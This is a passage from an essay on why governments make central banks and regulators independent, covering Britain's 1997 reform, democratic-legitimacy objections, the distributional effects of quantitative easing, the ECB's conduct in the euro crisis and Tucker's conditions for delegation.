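A government may delegate to bind the next one. This motive appears in the debate over Australia's Reserve Bank Act of 1959. A Labor government had tried to nationalize the private banks in 1947, but the High Court struck down its law. *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris, 2025) recounts that the Liberal government that later proposed the 1959 Act presented it as a defence of free enterprise against Labor's "socialization of banking". Labor members warned that it would shackle Parliament. But the Act let the treasurer overrule the bank after a set procedure, so it restricted future Labor governments much less than either side suggested.

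Governments may also make central banks more independent to satisfy lenders. Romelli found that countries strengthened independence after taking an IMF loan, but that banking, currency and government debt crises did not have this effect. This suggests that the shock of a crisis is not enough to persuade governments. Romelli also cites research by Bodea and Hicks, who found that competition for international capital made reform more likely. The motives probably vary with a country's wealth. Outside pressure and past inflation mattered more in developing economies, while reform in advanced ones depended more on economic growth, changes of cabinet and how divided the government was.

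Romelli's data also show that nationalist governments tended to reduce central bank independence after they were elected, which is hard to explain with the blame theory. They too could have used an independent central bank as a scapegoat, but they presumably valued control of interest rates more.

Governments may also copy an institution because respected countries have it. McNamara (2002) argues that the economic case for independent central banks is weaker than its supporters think, because evidence casts doubt on how serious the inflation problem was and whether delegation improves economic results. McNamara therefore draws on sociological findings that organizations often adopt one another's structures. Independent central banks might spread this way because they make a country look modern and well run, even if they do little to reduce inflation.

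Romelli's evidence that countries move towards their regional average fits this account. But a government might also follow its neighbours because it has seen their inflation fall or because it competes with them for investors. Counting reforms does not show why governments adopted them, so it helps to look at a case where the people involved gave their reasons.

### Britain in May 1997

Labour won the general election of 1 May 1997 after 18 years in opposition. Its manifesto had promised to make monetary policy decisions "free from short-term political manipulation", but had not said that the Bank of England would set interest rates. At that time the chancellor (the finance minister) set rates after a monthly meeting with the Bank's governor. People called these meetings the "Ken and Eddie Show", after the Conservative chancellor Kenneth Clarke and the governor Eddie George. The minutes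 became public a few weeks later.

Five days after the election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point and announced that the Bank would set rates from then on. HM Treasury's *Statement by the Chancellor on the central economic objectives* (1997) records his reasons. The public suspected that party politics influenced interest rates, and Brown thought this was one reason Britain paid higher long-term rates than most of its competitors. Britain was also one of the few major industrial countries whose central bank did not control interest rates, and countries with independent central banks had done better on inflation. Two weeks later, according to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, Brown told the Commons that the old arrangements had been "too short-termist" and had encouraged booms that ended in recession.

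Brown kept more power than the word "independence" suggests. He set the inflation target and chose the rate committee's four outside members. HM Treasury's *Letter to the Governor on the new Monetary Policy Framework* (1997) also gave the Treasury a non-voting representative at the committee's meetings and moved the management of government debt from the Bank to the Treasury. The letter ended by predicting that the new system would improve the credibility of British monetary policy.

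Ed Balls, then Brown's economic adviser, gave the fullest explanation in an October 1997 lecture, *Open Macroeconomics in an Open Economy* (Balls, 1997). He argued that the fixed rules of earlier governments had failed. Money supply targets had misled policymakers in the early 1980s, when financial deregulation changed the link between money and inflation, and the government had kept interest rates high during a deep recession. Britain's membership of the ERM had ended in what Balls called a "debacle". He concluded that governments needed discretion, but that investors in global capital markets would punish a government they did not trust to use it well. Balls said that a party returning to power after 18 years in opposition particularly needed to win that trust.

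Investors did respond. Between the day before the election and October, the interest rate on ten-year British government bonds fell from 7.4 to 6.6 percent. The gap with German bonds narrowed from 1.91 to 0.87 percentage points, so a general fall in European rates cannot explain the change. The inflation rate implied by bond prices also fell, from 3.8 to 3.2 percent. But some of the improvement may have come from the new fiscal rules and five-year plan to cut the deficit that the government also adopted during those months.

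These public explanations fit the commitment theory well, but a chancellor who wanted to escape blame would have been unlikely to say so. Balls's later recollections show that credibility was itself a political advantage for this government. In The Independent's *Daily catch-up*, he recalls that Labour "needed an anchor" against inflation and wanted neither an exchange-rate target nor the euro. He says that continuing the monthly meetings, which had been risky for Clarke, "would be disastrous for us". A Labour chancellor would have confirmed investors' suspicions by overruling the governor, or borne responsibility for the governor's decisions by always giving way.

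The Bank's independence also helped the Treasury in arguments within the government. Balls said it had "increased the power of the Treasury" (Civil Service World, *Balls: 'Free Bank boosted Treasury'*, 2012). When the prime minister wanted something the Treasury opposed, officials could warn that the Bank might raise interest rates in response. Balls said the Treasury had used the threat of higher mortgage rates to hold down increases in the minimum wage. In this case delegation increased political control, although the Treasury may have discovered the advantage only after the reform.

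The evidence that Brown mainly wanted to avoid blame is weaker. He could have left the first interest rate increase to the Bank but made it himself, though the statement did say that Labour had "inherited" the inflation risk. Giving up the power also had a political drawback. Margaret Thatcher had thought that a prime minister who handed interest rates to the Bank would be failing to take responsibility. About 25 years later, an insider told the UK Parliament that Brown had this objection in mind in those first days.

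A desire to bind the Conservatives seems an even less likely motive. Labour had a majority of 179 seats and little reason to expect an early defeat, and it made the change by ordinary statute, which a later Parliament could repeal. The Conservatives were also divided over the change. The Independent reported at the time that Norman Lamont, a former chancellor, welcomed it, while Michael Howard, a candidate for the party leadership, deplored it.

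In its reply to Brown in *Reforms to the UK monetary policy framework and financial services regulation*, the Bank of England said the real importance of the change was that it demonstrated the chancellor's commitment to stability. This suggests another reading, in which Brown gave up the power to set interest rates partly as a signal. A chancellor who planned to cut rates before elections would not have wanted to give up that power, so investors could infer that Brown had no such plan. The signal could work even if a later government was free to reverse the reform.

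### When governments make regulators independent

Evidence from one country cannot show which motives are common. *The Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) compares the formal independence of regulators and central banks across Western Europe. It examines the risk that a coalition with different preferences would replace the government, and the number of veto players, meaning the parties or institutions that must agree before policy can change.

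If governments delegate to bind their successors, agencies should be more independent where a government is more likely to lose power to its opponents. Gilardi found this pattern for regulators and the reverse for central banks. Countries with many veto players also had more independent central banks but less independent regulators.

The results for regulators are consistent with both the wish for credibility and the wish to bind successors. Where many parties can block a change, investors already have some assurance that the rules will last, so an independent regulator adds less than it would where one party can change the law by itself. Gilardi's earlier work on European utilities supports this, since opening markets to competition made governments more likely to create an independent regulator only in countries with few veto players. New competitors in these markets had a particular reason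 to want an independent regulator, because they feared ministers would favour the former state monopoly. But Jordana and Levi-Faur found the opposite in Latin America, where countries with many veto players were more likely to create independent regulators.

Independent central banks tend to be found where there are many veto players, perhaps because independence is worth little where a government can easily withdraw it. The same reasoning should apply to regulators, but they don't follow this pattern, and Gilardi calls the contrast an anomaly that existing theories cannot explain. Timing may be part of the reason. A government that expects to stay in office will benefit from the lower borrowing costs that a credible central bank can bring, while one about to lose power would leave that benefit to its opponents.

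Britain in 1997 fits only half of the pattern for central banks. The government was secure, which is consistent with Gilardi's results, but it faced few veto players. The study also provides little evidence about blame, since neither condition measures how unpopular a decision is or whom voters hold responsible for it.

### Whether voters move the blame

Laboratory evidence suggests that delegation can protect the person who delegates from punishment. *Shifting the Blame* (2012), by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, reports an experiment in which one player could divide money equally among four people or give most of it to themselves and one other person. The player could also let that other person decide. The two who lost out could then punish either of them. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unequal division, the losers mainly punished the second.

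Voters face a more complicated situation than participants in the experiment, where one identifiable person made the final choice. Prices depend on energy costs, taxes and public spending as well as interest rates. A government also appoints central bankers and may set their target, so voters can reasonably hold it responsible for the results. Brown's letter acknowledged that the government remained accountable to Parliament for economic policy as a whole.

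Past elections suggest that the protection from blame is limited. The ERM gave British ministers a rule to point to, but when the pound fell out of it in September 1992, the Conservatives lost their reputation for economic competence. American voters punished the Democrats for high prices in 2024 even though the independent Fed had set interest rates. Voters might still have been angrier if ministers or the president had set the rates, but we cannot tell from these cases how much angrier.

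An agency may take more of the blame when people accept that its decisions require expertise. When NICE came under intense pressure over the breast cancer drug Herceptin in 2005 and 2006, its formal procedures and habit of deferring to scientific experts helped it withstand the pressure. An agency whose judgement the public distrusts would protect a minister less, so even a minister who cares only about avoiding blame has some reason to appoint competent people.

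### Whether the motive matters

Politicians can benefit from delegation without the public losing. A factory owner who installs smoke alarms only to reduce the insurance bill still protects the workers. Balls says that when the economy slowed in late 1998 and 1999, the Bank cut interest rates more aggressively than politicians would have. If he is right, borrowers and people at risk of losing their jobs benefited, whatever the Treasury had hoped to gain.

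Delegating out of a selfish wish to avoid blame can make the arrangement last longer, which partly answers McCallum's objection that a government could still overrule its central bank. A minister who did so would take back responsibility for interest rates and be blamed for the next increase, so the governments that most want to avoid blame have the strongest reason not to interfere.

The motive matters more for predicting which decisions politicians will delegate and on what terms. A government that wants credibility should delegate decisions where people have to rely on its promises, and should state the agency's goal clearly enough that they can judge its results. A government that wants to avoid blame will delegate the most unpopular decisions, and may prefer a vague goal because a precise one would show voters how much it had already decided. By that standard, the British reform looks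 better than its mixed motives might suggest. The government had to publish the inflation target and confirm it in each budget, and the committee had to publish its members' votes.

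## The objection that unelected experts make political choices

Critics of independence argue that the decisions governments handed over were always partly political. When a central bank raises interest rates, savers gain, borrowers lose and some people lose their jobs. Nobody elected the officials who make that choice. Publishing an inflation target does not answer the objection, because officials still decide a great deal once the target is set. The critics add that questioning officials afterwards does not let voters change the policy, and that central banks gained much larger powers after 2008 although their legal mandates hardly changed.

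### Who gains and who loses from an interest rate

Suppose interest rates rise by one percentage point and commercial banks pass on the whole increase. A household with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage pays about £2,000 more a year, while a retired couple with £50,000 in savings earns £500 more. Higher rates also affect people's jobs. In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, van 't Klooster cites an estimate that a one-point rise by the Fed cuts industrial production by 4.3 percent over two years. Other economists have found smaller effects.

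Two central banks that faced a similar dilemma made opposite choices. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. The Bank allowed the overshoot because it calculated that preventing it would put 250,000 people out of work. After German reunification in 1990, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, refused to let inflation rise, and a deep recession followed. In the model of inflation bias, the two banks were choosing the weight $\lambda$ that society puts on output relative to inflation. No central bank law sets a value for $\lambda$. Even the Bank of England, which receives its target from the Treasury, has to decide how many jobs it will risk to return to the target quickly.

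Central bankers usually reply that monetary policy changes only prices in the long run, so a central bank merely guides the economy back to its normal level of output. Mario Draghi, the ECB's president from 2011 to 2019, recalls in *Central bank independence* that before the financial crisis people thought interest rate policy had few distributional effects.

Van 't Klooster answers that nobody can observe the normal level of output, and that central bankers disagree even about what causes inflation. A recession can also do lasting damage to employment and wages. A 55-year-old who loses a job in a recession may never find another, even if the economy recovers. The economist Joseph Stiglitz similarly argues in *A Revolution in Monetary Policy* (2013) that letting unemployment rise out of excessive zeal against inflation has long-term consequences that are hard to correct.

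If officials have to weigh some people's interests against others', it matters who they are. In his earlier lecture, *Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1998), Stiglitz called for more democracy in choosing them and more representative governing bodies. Van 't Klooster cites data the political scientist Christopher Adolph collected on 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000. Of the policymakers, 95 percent were men and 47 percent had never worked outside finance or government. Those from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government did. Supporters of Rogoff's conservative banker might welcome that preference, but Rogoff's theory assumes that society chose such a banker deliberately, and few voters know they have made that choice.

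Regulators face similar choices. Ofgem has to decide how much of the cost of energy networks goes into a fixed daily charge and how much into the price of each unit. A higher daily charge hurts people who use little energy, while a higher unit price hurts people in badly insulated homes. Many people in both groups are poor. Engineers and economists can estimate who would pay what, but those estimates can't determine which group ought to pay more.

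The obvious reply is that all policy affects who gains and who loses. Leaving interest rates unchanged favours some people, and so does a competition authority's decision to block a merger. The economist Paul Samuelson told Congress in 1964 that American life had no place for a central bank answerable only to its own discretion. Van 't Klooster thinks this principle is too broad, because it would also require abolishing competition authorities and financial supervisors, and would prevent an elected government from delegating when it judged that best for its citizens. He adds that private bankers, who are also unelected, decide who can borrow to buy a house or start a business.

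The philosopher Peter Dietsch reaches a similar position in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019). Barring independent agencies from ever making distributional trade-offs would mean ending central bank independence, which Dietsch considers as undesirable as leaving those trade-offs unchecked. Critics therefore have to show not only that central banks create winners and losers, but also that elected politicians did not make the important choices and cannot easily revise them.

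### Accountability and the power to steer

In *Democratizing Money*, the political theorist Leah Downey (2021) tries to show this for the United States. Downey starts from the premise that in a democracy elected officials should steer policy. Under the usual arrangement, a legislature sets limits for the central bank in advance and later checks whether it stayed within them. A congressional committee can make the Fed's chair explain a decision, but it has no say in the next one. Downey argues that this arrangement weakens the link between voters and policy over time, because central bank officials decide how to handle new problems that the limits don't cover, and legislators gradually stop thinking of money as something they could govern.

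The Fed's review of its strategy is an example. In 2019 its officials toured the country, held public events and consulted academics. In August 2020 the Fed announced that after a period below 2 percent, it would aim for inflation somewhat above 2 percent for a while. It dropped this approach in 2025. Congress voted on neither change, although both concerned how much inflation Americans should accept. Van 't Klooster notes that elected governments typically have no say in such reviews, including the one the ECB completed in 2021.

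Hughes replies in *Banking on Democracy*, a review of Downey's later book, that Congress has authority over the Fed and often uses it. Since 1980, Congress has changed which banks the Fed regulates, how it supervises them and how it carries out monetary policy. Congress has also required the Fed to test whether banks could survive a crisis, and enabled it to lend to medium-sized businesses and buy corporate debt. Hughes also doubts that legislators could manage agencies continuously. They would have to choose which antitrust cases the FTC brings, for example, and might soon decide to delegate to experts again.

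The record supports Hughes on the Fed's powers but much less on how it uses them. Most of the changes on his list concern banking regulation and lending, and none specified how the Fed should weigh jobs against inflation. Congress may have stayed silent because it was content. Downey would answer that we cannot tell consent from neglect unless Congress regularly has to decide, and for that reason wants legislatures to "know and regularly show" their power over agencies.

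Delegation can also make it harder to tell who is responsible for the economy. Milton Friedman read all the Fed's annual reports from 1913 onwards. In good years the Fed described monetary policy as a powerful tool that it had used skilfully, and in depressions as one tool among many, with very limited power. Politicians also avoid responsibility when they leave the central bank to support the economy alone and then blame it for the side effects of low interest rates.

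Some political scientists think that removing large questions from elections damages democracy more widely. Colin Crouch's *Post-Democracy* (2004) describes countries where free elections still change governments, but professional campaigners control public debate and politicians settle policy in private with business elites. Peter Mair's *Ruling the Void* (2013) argues that citizens have withdrawn from parties, as falling membership and turnout show, while party leaders have withdrawn into state institutions. Handing decisions to experts suited both citizens and leaders, but it left the parties with less to disagree about.

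Mair thought the European Union made this worse because voters had no effective way to organize opposition within it, and so turned to opposing the EU itself. This could happen with monetary policy. A French voter who wants lower interest rates cannot elect a government that will set them, since the ECB sets rates for the whole euro area. A party that takes up the demand can only complain or propose leaving the euro, so a disagreement over one policy can become a dispute about the whole system.

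It is hard to test how much central banks contributed to this. Van 't Klooster points out that no countries with government-controlled monetary policy remain for comparison, and that most people would find money an obscure topic under any arrangement. Party membership in Britain and several other countries also began to fall long before central banks became independent. Mair and Crouch are more convincing about the combined effect of moving many decisions out of politics than about the effect of any single transfer.

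Pino (2025), in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, objects that healthy democracies put some matters beyond the legislature's reach, such as freedom of speech and the rights of the accused. He also doubts that Downey speaks for the public, because voters hate inflation more than almost anything else. The comparison with rights is loose, as Pino partly concedes. A right to a fair trial protects everyone from a temporary majority, whereas an interest rate decision benefits some people at the expense of others. But his point about inflation matters, because a legislature that took back control might well ask for much the same policy.

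### Bond buying and household wealth

By early 2009, the Fed and the Bank of England had cut short-term interest rates almost to zero, but the US and British economies were still shrinking. Both banks turned to quantitative easing (QE), buying large quantities of bonds with newly created money. A ten-year government bond that pays £3 a year and returns £100 at the end is worth £100 if investors require a return of 3 percent. If the central bank's purchases push that return down to 2 percent, the price rises to about £109. The owner gains about £9 at once, and governments and companies can borrow more cheaply. Investors who sell their bonds often buy shares or property instead, so those prices rise too.

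Central banks bought assets on an enormous scale. *The theory of credit and macroeconomic stability*, by Stiglitz, reports that in 2016 the Fed's assets had reached 25 percent of GDP, the Bank of England's 21 percent, the ECB's more than 31 percent and the Bank of Japan's 82 percent. The ECB had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds by the end of 2018 and started buying again a year later. Purchases grew further during the pandemic, and the Fed's assets peaked at about $9 trillion in 2022, up from less than $1 trillion before the financial crisis. The Bank of Japan also bought shares, and by 2018 it was among the ten largest shareholders in 40 percent of Japan's listed companies.

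The most detailed British evidence on who gained from monetary easing comes from the Bank of England's own staff. In *The distributional impact of monetary policy easing in the UK* (2018), Bunn, Pugh and Yeates combined estimates of how policy had affected jobs, interest payments and asset prices with a survey of what households earned, owned and owed. They compared what happened with a hypothetical Britain in which monetary policy had not eased after 2007. In that scenario, GDP in 2014 would have been 8 percent lower, unemployment 4 percentage points higher, house prices 20 percent lower and asset prices in general 25 percent lower, according to the Intergenerational Foundation's *What impact has monetary policy had on intergenerational fairness?* (2018).

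Bunn and colleagues estimated that easier policy had raised the wealth of the richest tenth of households by about £350,000 each and that of the poorest tenth by about £3,000. Van 't Klooster attributes these gains to bond buying alone, but the estimates also include the effects of interest rate cuts. Bunn and colleagues nevertheless concluded that policy had hardly changed inequality, because most households gained by similar percentages. As the campaign group Positive Money noted, the percentage gain was largest at the bottom, where many households own so little that a small sum is a large percentage gain. Younger households gained most in income, mainly because more of them kept their jobs, while those near retirement gained most in wealth.

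Both sides can use these figures because they measure inequality differently. If one household has £10,000 and another £1 million, and both gain 10 percent, the second is still 100 times as rich, but the gap has grown from £990,000 to £1,089,000. A young couple saving for a deposit will care about the gap, since they have to buy a house from somebody whose wealth has risen. Bloomberg View's *QE and Inequality* criticized the Bank for adding up effects that worked in opposite directions, which hides who gained and who lost. Stiglitz's 2013 lecture gives the example of cautious older people who lost income because they had put their savings into government bonds.

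Studies of other countries also disagree. Coibion and colleagues, in *Innocent Bystanders?* (2017), used American household surveys from 1980 onwards and found that unexpected increases in interest rates made earnings, incomes and spending more unequal. This suggests that lower rates help people on low incomes, who are more likely to lose their jobs in a downturn. Lenza and Slacalek, two ECB economists, found that bond buying slightly reduced income inequality in the four largest euro countries for the same reason, but barely affected wealth inequality.

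*Monetary Policy and Inequality*, by Andersen and colleagues, found the reverse in Denmark, using tax and other official records covering the whole population from 1987 to 2014. Denmark ties its currency to the euro, and earlier tied it to the German mark, so its interest rates largely follow decisions made for other economies. This makes it easier to separate the effects of interest rates from those of conditions in Denmark. Cutting interest rates by one percentage point raised disposable income over two years by less than 0.5 percent at the bottom of the income distribution, about 1.5 percent in the middle and more than 5 percent at the top. Richer people gained more from cheaper borrowing and rising asset prices because they had larger debts and owned more shares.

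The Danish data are unusually complete, but the study covers ordinary interest rate changes in a country with large household debts and a strong welfare state, where losing a job may reduce income less than in the United States. Together, the studies do not support the claim that bond buying caused a large rise in inequality, nor do they show that it was the fairest way to support the economy. Most of them estimate what would have happened if the central bank had done less. A critic may agree that doing less would have been worse for nearly everyone and still prefer that the central bank had sent money directly to households, or that the government had borrowed to build houses.

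Central bankers reply that they had no power to tax or spend, and that governments were cutting spending. In Britain, an elected politician, the chancellor, also approved each increase in the Bank's purchases, and the Treasury agreed to keep the profits and cover the losses. The Treasury had received about £124 billion by 2022, but then interest rates rose and it had to start paying the Bank. Ministers had therefore exposed taxpayers to a large financial risk, which Parliament did not debate as it would have debated a spending programme of that size.

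### The European Central Bank in the euro crisis

The ECB faced the strongest accusations of political interference. From 2010, investors doubted that several euro countries could repay their debts. Van 't Klooster says the ECB bought €185 billion of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish bonds to hold down their borrowing costs. It also wrote to governments about matters well outside monetary policy.

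In November 2010, Jean-Claude Trichet, then the ECB's president, warned Ireland's finance minister that emergency loans to Irish banks would continue only if the government asked for an international rescue and committed to budget cuts and reforms. Ireland applied two days later, though talks had already begun. In August 2011, Trichet and Draghi, who was about to succeed him, wrote to Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. They asked for faster deficit reduction, pension reform, and changes to wage bargaining and the rules on dismissing workers. The ECB began buying Italian bonds a few days later, and Berlusconi resigned that November.

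Downey treats this as evidence that the ECB restricted democratic politics, while Hughes lists it among Downey's less plausible claims. Berlusconi had also lost his majority in parliament, so the letter was not the only cause of his resignation. But the letter is troubling even if it had no effect on that, because employment law is a central election issue and a government that badly needs the ECB to buy its bonds cannot easily refuse its advice.

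In July 2012, Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. That September, the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme under which it could buy unlimited amounts of a country's short-term bonds if the country first accepted conditions from the euro governments' rescue fund. The interest rate on Spain's ten-year bonds fell from more than 7 percent in late July to little more than 5 percent by the end of the year, and the ECB never had to buy any bonds under the programme.

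Defenders of the ECB say nobody else could have acted in time. The permanent rescue fund did not open until October 2012, it could lend only a limited amount, and changing the EU treaties would have required every member state to agree. Van 't Klooster, who wants the ECB reformed, accepts that governments might not have chosen differently during the immediate crisis. The need for speed was a much better reason to buy bonds, or promise to, than to advise Italy on employment law. The 2012 programme dealt with part of this problem by leaving the conditions to a fund that elected governments controlled.

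German critics took the ECB to court over the 2012 programme and its later bond buying. EU law forbids the ECB to lend directly to governments, and the plaintiffs argued that buying government bonds was an indirect way of lending to them. They also argued that the ECB was making economic policy without authority. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court doubted in 2014 that the 2012 programme was legal, but accepted it in 2016 after the EU's Court of Justice upheld it.

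In the case about the later purchases, however, the German court ruled on 5 May 2020 that the ECB had exceeded its powers because it had not shown that the benefits of its purchases were in proportion to their effects on economic policy. The court cited effects on savers, house prices, government debt and weak companies that low interest rates kept in business. It also refused to follow the EU court, which had approved the programme in 2018. But it did not find that the ECB had unlawfully financed governments. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB explained how it had weighed the economic effects.

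The ECB supplied documents through the Bundesbank, Germany's parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. The judges had accepted much of the critics' case, since they treated the effects on savers and borrowers as relevant even for a bank charged with keeping prices stable. Their remedy fits less well with that case, because they asked the ECB to give better reasons and so left the same officials to balance savers against borrowers. The judges did not face voters either, and they were reviewing a policy for one country when it affected the whole euro area.

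### The dispute over climate aims

When the ECB began buying company bonds in 2016, it tried to avoid favouring any industry by buying in proportion to the market. A company that had issued 1 percent of the eligible bonds would make up roughly 1 percent of the purchases. Companies with high carbon emissions, such as energy and car firms, issue a lot of bonds, so this rule led the ECB to buy a lot of theirs. The national central banks that carried out the programme bought bonds from oil and gas companies in Spain and Italy, car makers in Germany and the airline Ryanair. The early purchases did not include renewable energy.

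In October 2022, the ECB began to favour companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds. Supporters of the change could point to the EU treaty, which requires the ECB to support the Union's general economic policies as long as this doesn't endanger price stability. Those policies include sustainable development and other broad aims such as peace and cultural diversity, so officials have to choose which to pursue. Jens Weidmann, the Bundesbank's president until 2021, had argued that it was up to governments to penalize or promote particular industries. But buying bonds in line with the market also helped some companies more than others, so the ECB could not avoid taking a position.

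The Fed took a different view, and its chair, Jerome Powell, said in 2023 that it would not be a "climate policymaker". Even so, its behaviour changed with American politics. Van 't Klooster recounts that the Fed stayed out of an international network of central banks on climate risk during Donald Trump's first presidency and announced soon after Joe Biden's election that it would join. It left in January 2025, days before Trump returned to office. Informal adjustments by officials who sense a change in the political mood are a weak substitute for instructions that voters can see, though the Fed's shifts could reassure people who fear that central banks ignore elected governments.

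Britain came closer to giving such an instruction in March 2021, when the chancellor added the transition to a net zero economy to the economic policies that the Bank of England must support. The Bank then changed how it chose company bonds, and voters who disliked the policy knew to blame the chancellor. No single government could do the same for the ECB, so its governing council made the choice itself.

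### What the critics would change

Downey proposes requiring Congress to renew the Fed's charter at regular intervals, which would force it to reconsider the Fed's structure and purpose. Congress would also issue guidance on credit every year, much as it passes an annual budget. Hughes says that under such a system Congress might make mortgages cheaper and loans to private equity firms more expensive, or use cheap credit to support green technology or a border wall.

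Annual guidance of this kind need not give politicians control of interest rates, so it does not directly revive the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described. But it is hard to separate from interest-rate policy. If Congress ordered cheap loans for several popular industries, the extra spending would push up prices, and the Fed would have to raise interest rates for other borrowers to meet its inflation target. Politicians could take credit for the cheap loans and blame the Fed for the higher rates.

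Van 't Klooster suggests more modest changes. Legislatures could specify in a central bank's mandate how to weigh its goals, governments could have more say when those goals conflict, and central banks could recruit people from a wider range of careers. He would leave the choice among these reforms to elected governments. Officials could also rely on decisions that legislatures have already made, for example by using an official list of green investments instead of drawing up their own.

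Conservative critics often make the same complaint but propose the opposite remedy. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Katz and Miran (2024) argue that the Fed has unwisely expanded into "inherently political areas". Pino describes a solution in which the Fed would deal only with price stability and lose most of its regulatory powers, while an ordinary agency more accountable to Congress would take over those that remained. The Supreme Court accepted a constitutional version of the critics' argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so the president can now dismiss the heads of most such agencies at will.

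A narrower central bank would make fewer political choices, but somebody would still have to make them in a crisis. If the Fed had been able to change only short-term interest rates in 2009, it could have done little more once they were close to zero, and Congress would have needed to spend more, and quickly. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, would allow delegation only under conditions meant to keep the large distributional choices with legislators.

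## The defence of independence under democratic conditions

Some defenders of independence accept that experts make political choices, and conclude that governments should insulate only certain tasks, on terms that the legislature sets. Tucker (2018) worked out such terms in detail in *Unelected Power*. His main concern was legitimacy, which helps a system of government survive its inevitable failures. Voters angry about a failure can remove a government without turning against the whole system. Because they cannot vote out a central banker, repeated failures by unelected officials may slowly erode their trust in the system itself.

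### Tucker's conditions for delegating

Expertise alone does not justify independence. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker points out that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. Britain had roughly this arrangement for interest rates before 1997. Tucker thinks the best reason for insulating officials is to make a government's promises credible, which advice cannot do. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his full list of conditions.

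The public has to agree broadly on the agency's purpose, after wide debate, and the agreement should be reasonably stable. Price stability and financial stability qualify because hardly anyone wants high and erratic inflation or more financial crises. Voters are too divided over environmental policy for it to qualify.

The legislature also has to set a goal that outsiders can monitor. Writing for the Cato Institute, Tucker contrasts a numerical inflation target with an instruction to maintain price stability and full employment over the medium to long term, under which an official could defend almost any interest rate. If an agency has several goals, the legislature should rank them. A precise goal also makes it harder for politicians to change policy by appointing allies. Legislators must understand what they enact. Tucker doubts that they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate,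 which is central to most formulas for setting rates, but expects they could tell a voter why low inflation is good. This is a reason to put an inflation target, rather than a formula, into law.

The case for independence requires a real commitment problem and officials who have some reason to keep the commitment. Economists often assume that officials will keep it. Tucker's explanation is that officials value esteem, and they keep to their mandate if they care more about their reputation for fulfilling it than about popularity or their next job. Independence would therefore achieve little in a society that admired officials for pleasing the president.

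Even then, the agency's job must not require big choices about distribution or society's values. Without this condition, Tucker's argument would justify handing most of government to independent agencies, since nearly all of government involves commitment problems.

Procedures restrain officials in the decisions left to them. A committee should decide by equal votes, its members should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. The agency should publish the principles it will follow when it uses its discretion. It must not create criminal offences or impose ruinous fines, and it should interfere with people's liberties no more than its goal requires. Tucker therefore objects to across-the-board limits on how much people can borrow relative to their income or home value, since less invasive options exist.

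Agencies should be transparent enough for the legislature to judge how well the officials are doing their job and, separately, whether delegating to them still makes sense. They should also publish data that lets outside researchers check their forecasts.

Finally, the law should specify what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers during a disaster. Only elected politicians may extend those powers. If the agency has the legal power to act in a way that legislators and the public never imagined, it should try to consult elected representatives first. Tucker thinks the ECB should have consulted them.

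### Interest rates, bank supervision and taxes

The table applies these conditions to three tasks. Tucker himself rules out delegating tax and criticizes bank supervision as it stands.

| Condition | Setting interest rates | Supervising banks | Setting tax rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled purpose | Yes, low and stable inflation | Yes, avoiding banking crises | No, parties disagree about who should pay and how much |
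| Goal that outsiders can monitor | Yes, with a numerical target | Rarely; "safety and soundness" has no agreed measure | Partly; revenue is easy to measure, fairness is not |
| Commitment problem | Yes | Yes, politicians may tolerate risky lending during a boom | Yes, a government can promise low taxes on factories and raise them after companies have built |
| No big choices of value or distribution | Mostly, for ordinary rate changes | Only if legislators decide how safe banks should be | No |
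| Set procedures | Yes, in most countries | Possible | Possible |
| Transparency | High | Low, because findings on individual banks are usually secret | High |
| Rules for emergencies | Often missing for unusual measures | Often unclear for failing banks | Less necessary if the legislature decides |

Setting interest rates passes most easily, though only if the weight officials put on jobs does not count as a big choice. Tucker also has a constitutional argument for keeping this power from ministers. A government that controlled the creation of money could pay for its spending without asking the legislature for taxes, or reduce its debts through inflation. An independent central bank therefore protects the legislature's control of taxation. But this argument does not show that the legislature itself should give up the power, and Tucker acknowledges that a committee of Congress could hold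 it instead.

Bank supervision has a widely shared purpose, but legislators cannot monitor it adequately because supervisors have insisted that they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition. Legislators therefore cannot judge supervisors' work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime. The public learned how many warnings from Fed supervisors Silicon Valley Bank had left unresolved only after the bank collapsed in March 2023.

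Tucker's remedy is for politicians to decide how resilient the banking system should be, for example by setting a limit on the expected frequency of severe crises. Such a limit would be hard to monitor. Suppose the legislature will accept one crisis every 50 years on average. A supervisor who met that standard would get through a decade without a crisis about 82 percent of the time. One who allowed a crisis every 20 years on average would still have a crisis-free decade about 60 percent of the time, so legislators could learn little from ten quiet years. They would also have to look at indirect evidence, such as how much capital banks hold and how they perform in published stress tests.

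Taxation fails the test for delegation even though it has a serious commitment problem. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) mentions two proposals to delegate part of it anyway. Blinder suggested giving some aspects of fiscal policy to a body like an independent central bank, and the Business Council of Australia wanted an agency to set tax policy within limits imposed by the legislature.

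A narrow version of this idea might nearly pass. Suppose Parliament decided how to share out the tax burden, and an agency could only raise or lower every bill by the same percentage to steady the economy. A 5 percent increase would add £100 to a £2,000 tax bill and £2,000 to a £40,000 bill, preserving the division Parliament chose. Voters who want a smaller state could still object, unless the agency had to balance its increases and cuts over time.

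### Which tasks suit officials who never face re-election

Economists reach a similar division of tasks by comparing incentives. Alesina and Tabellini assume that a policy's result depends on the policymaker's ability, effort and luck, and that nobody can observe these separately. An appointed official wants to look as able as possible, because a reputation for talent brings esteem and better jobs. A politician wants results good enough for re-election and gains nothing by exceeding that standard.

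Let $\sigma_\theta^2$ be the variance of ability among policymakers and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of luck. If a good reputation and political office are equally valuable, each policymaker works until the cost of a little more effort equals the following amount:

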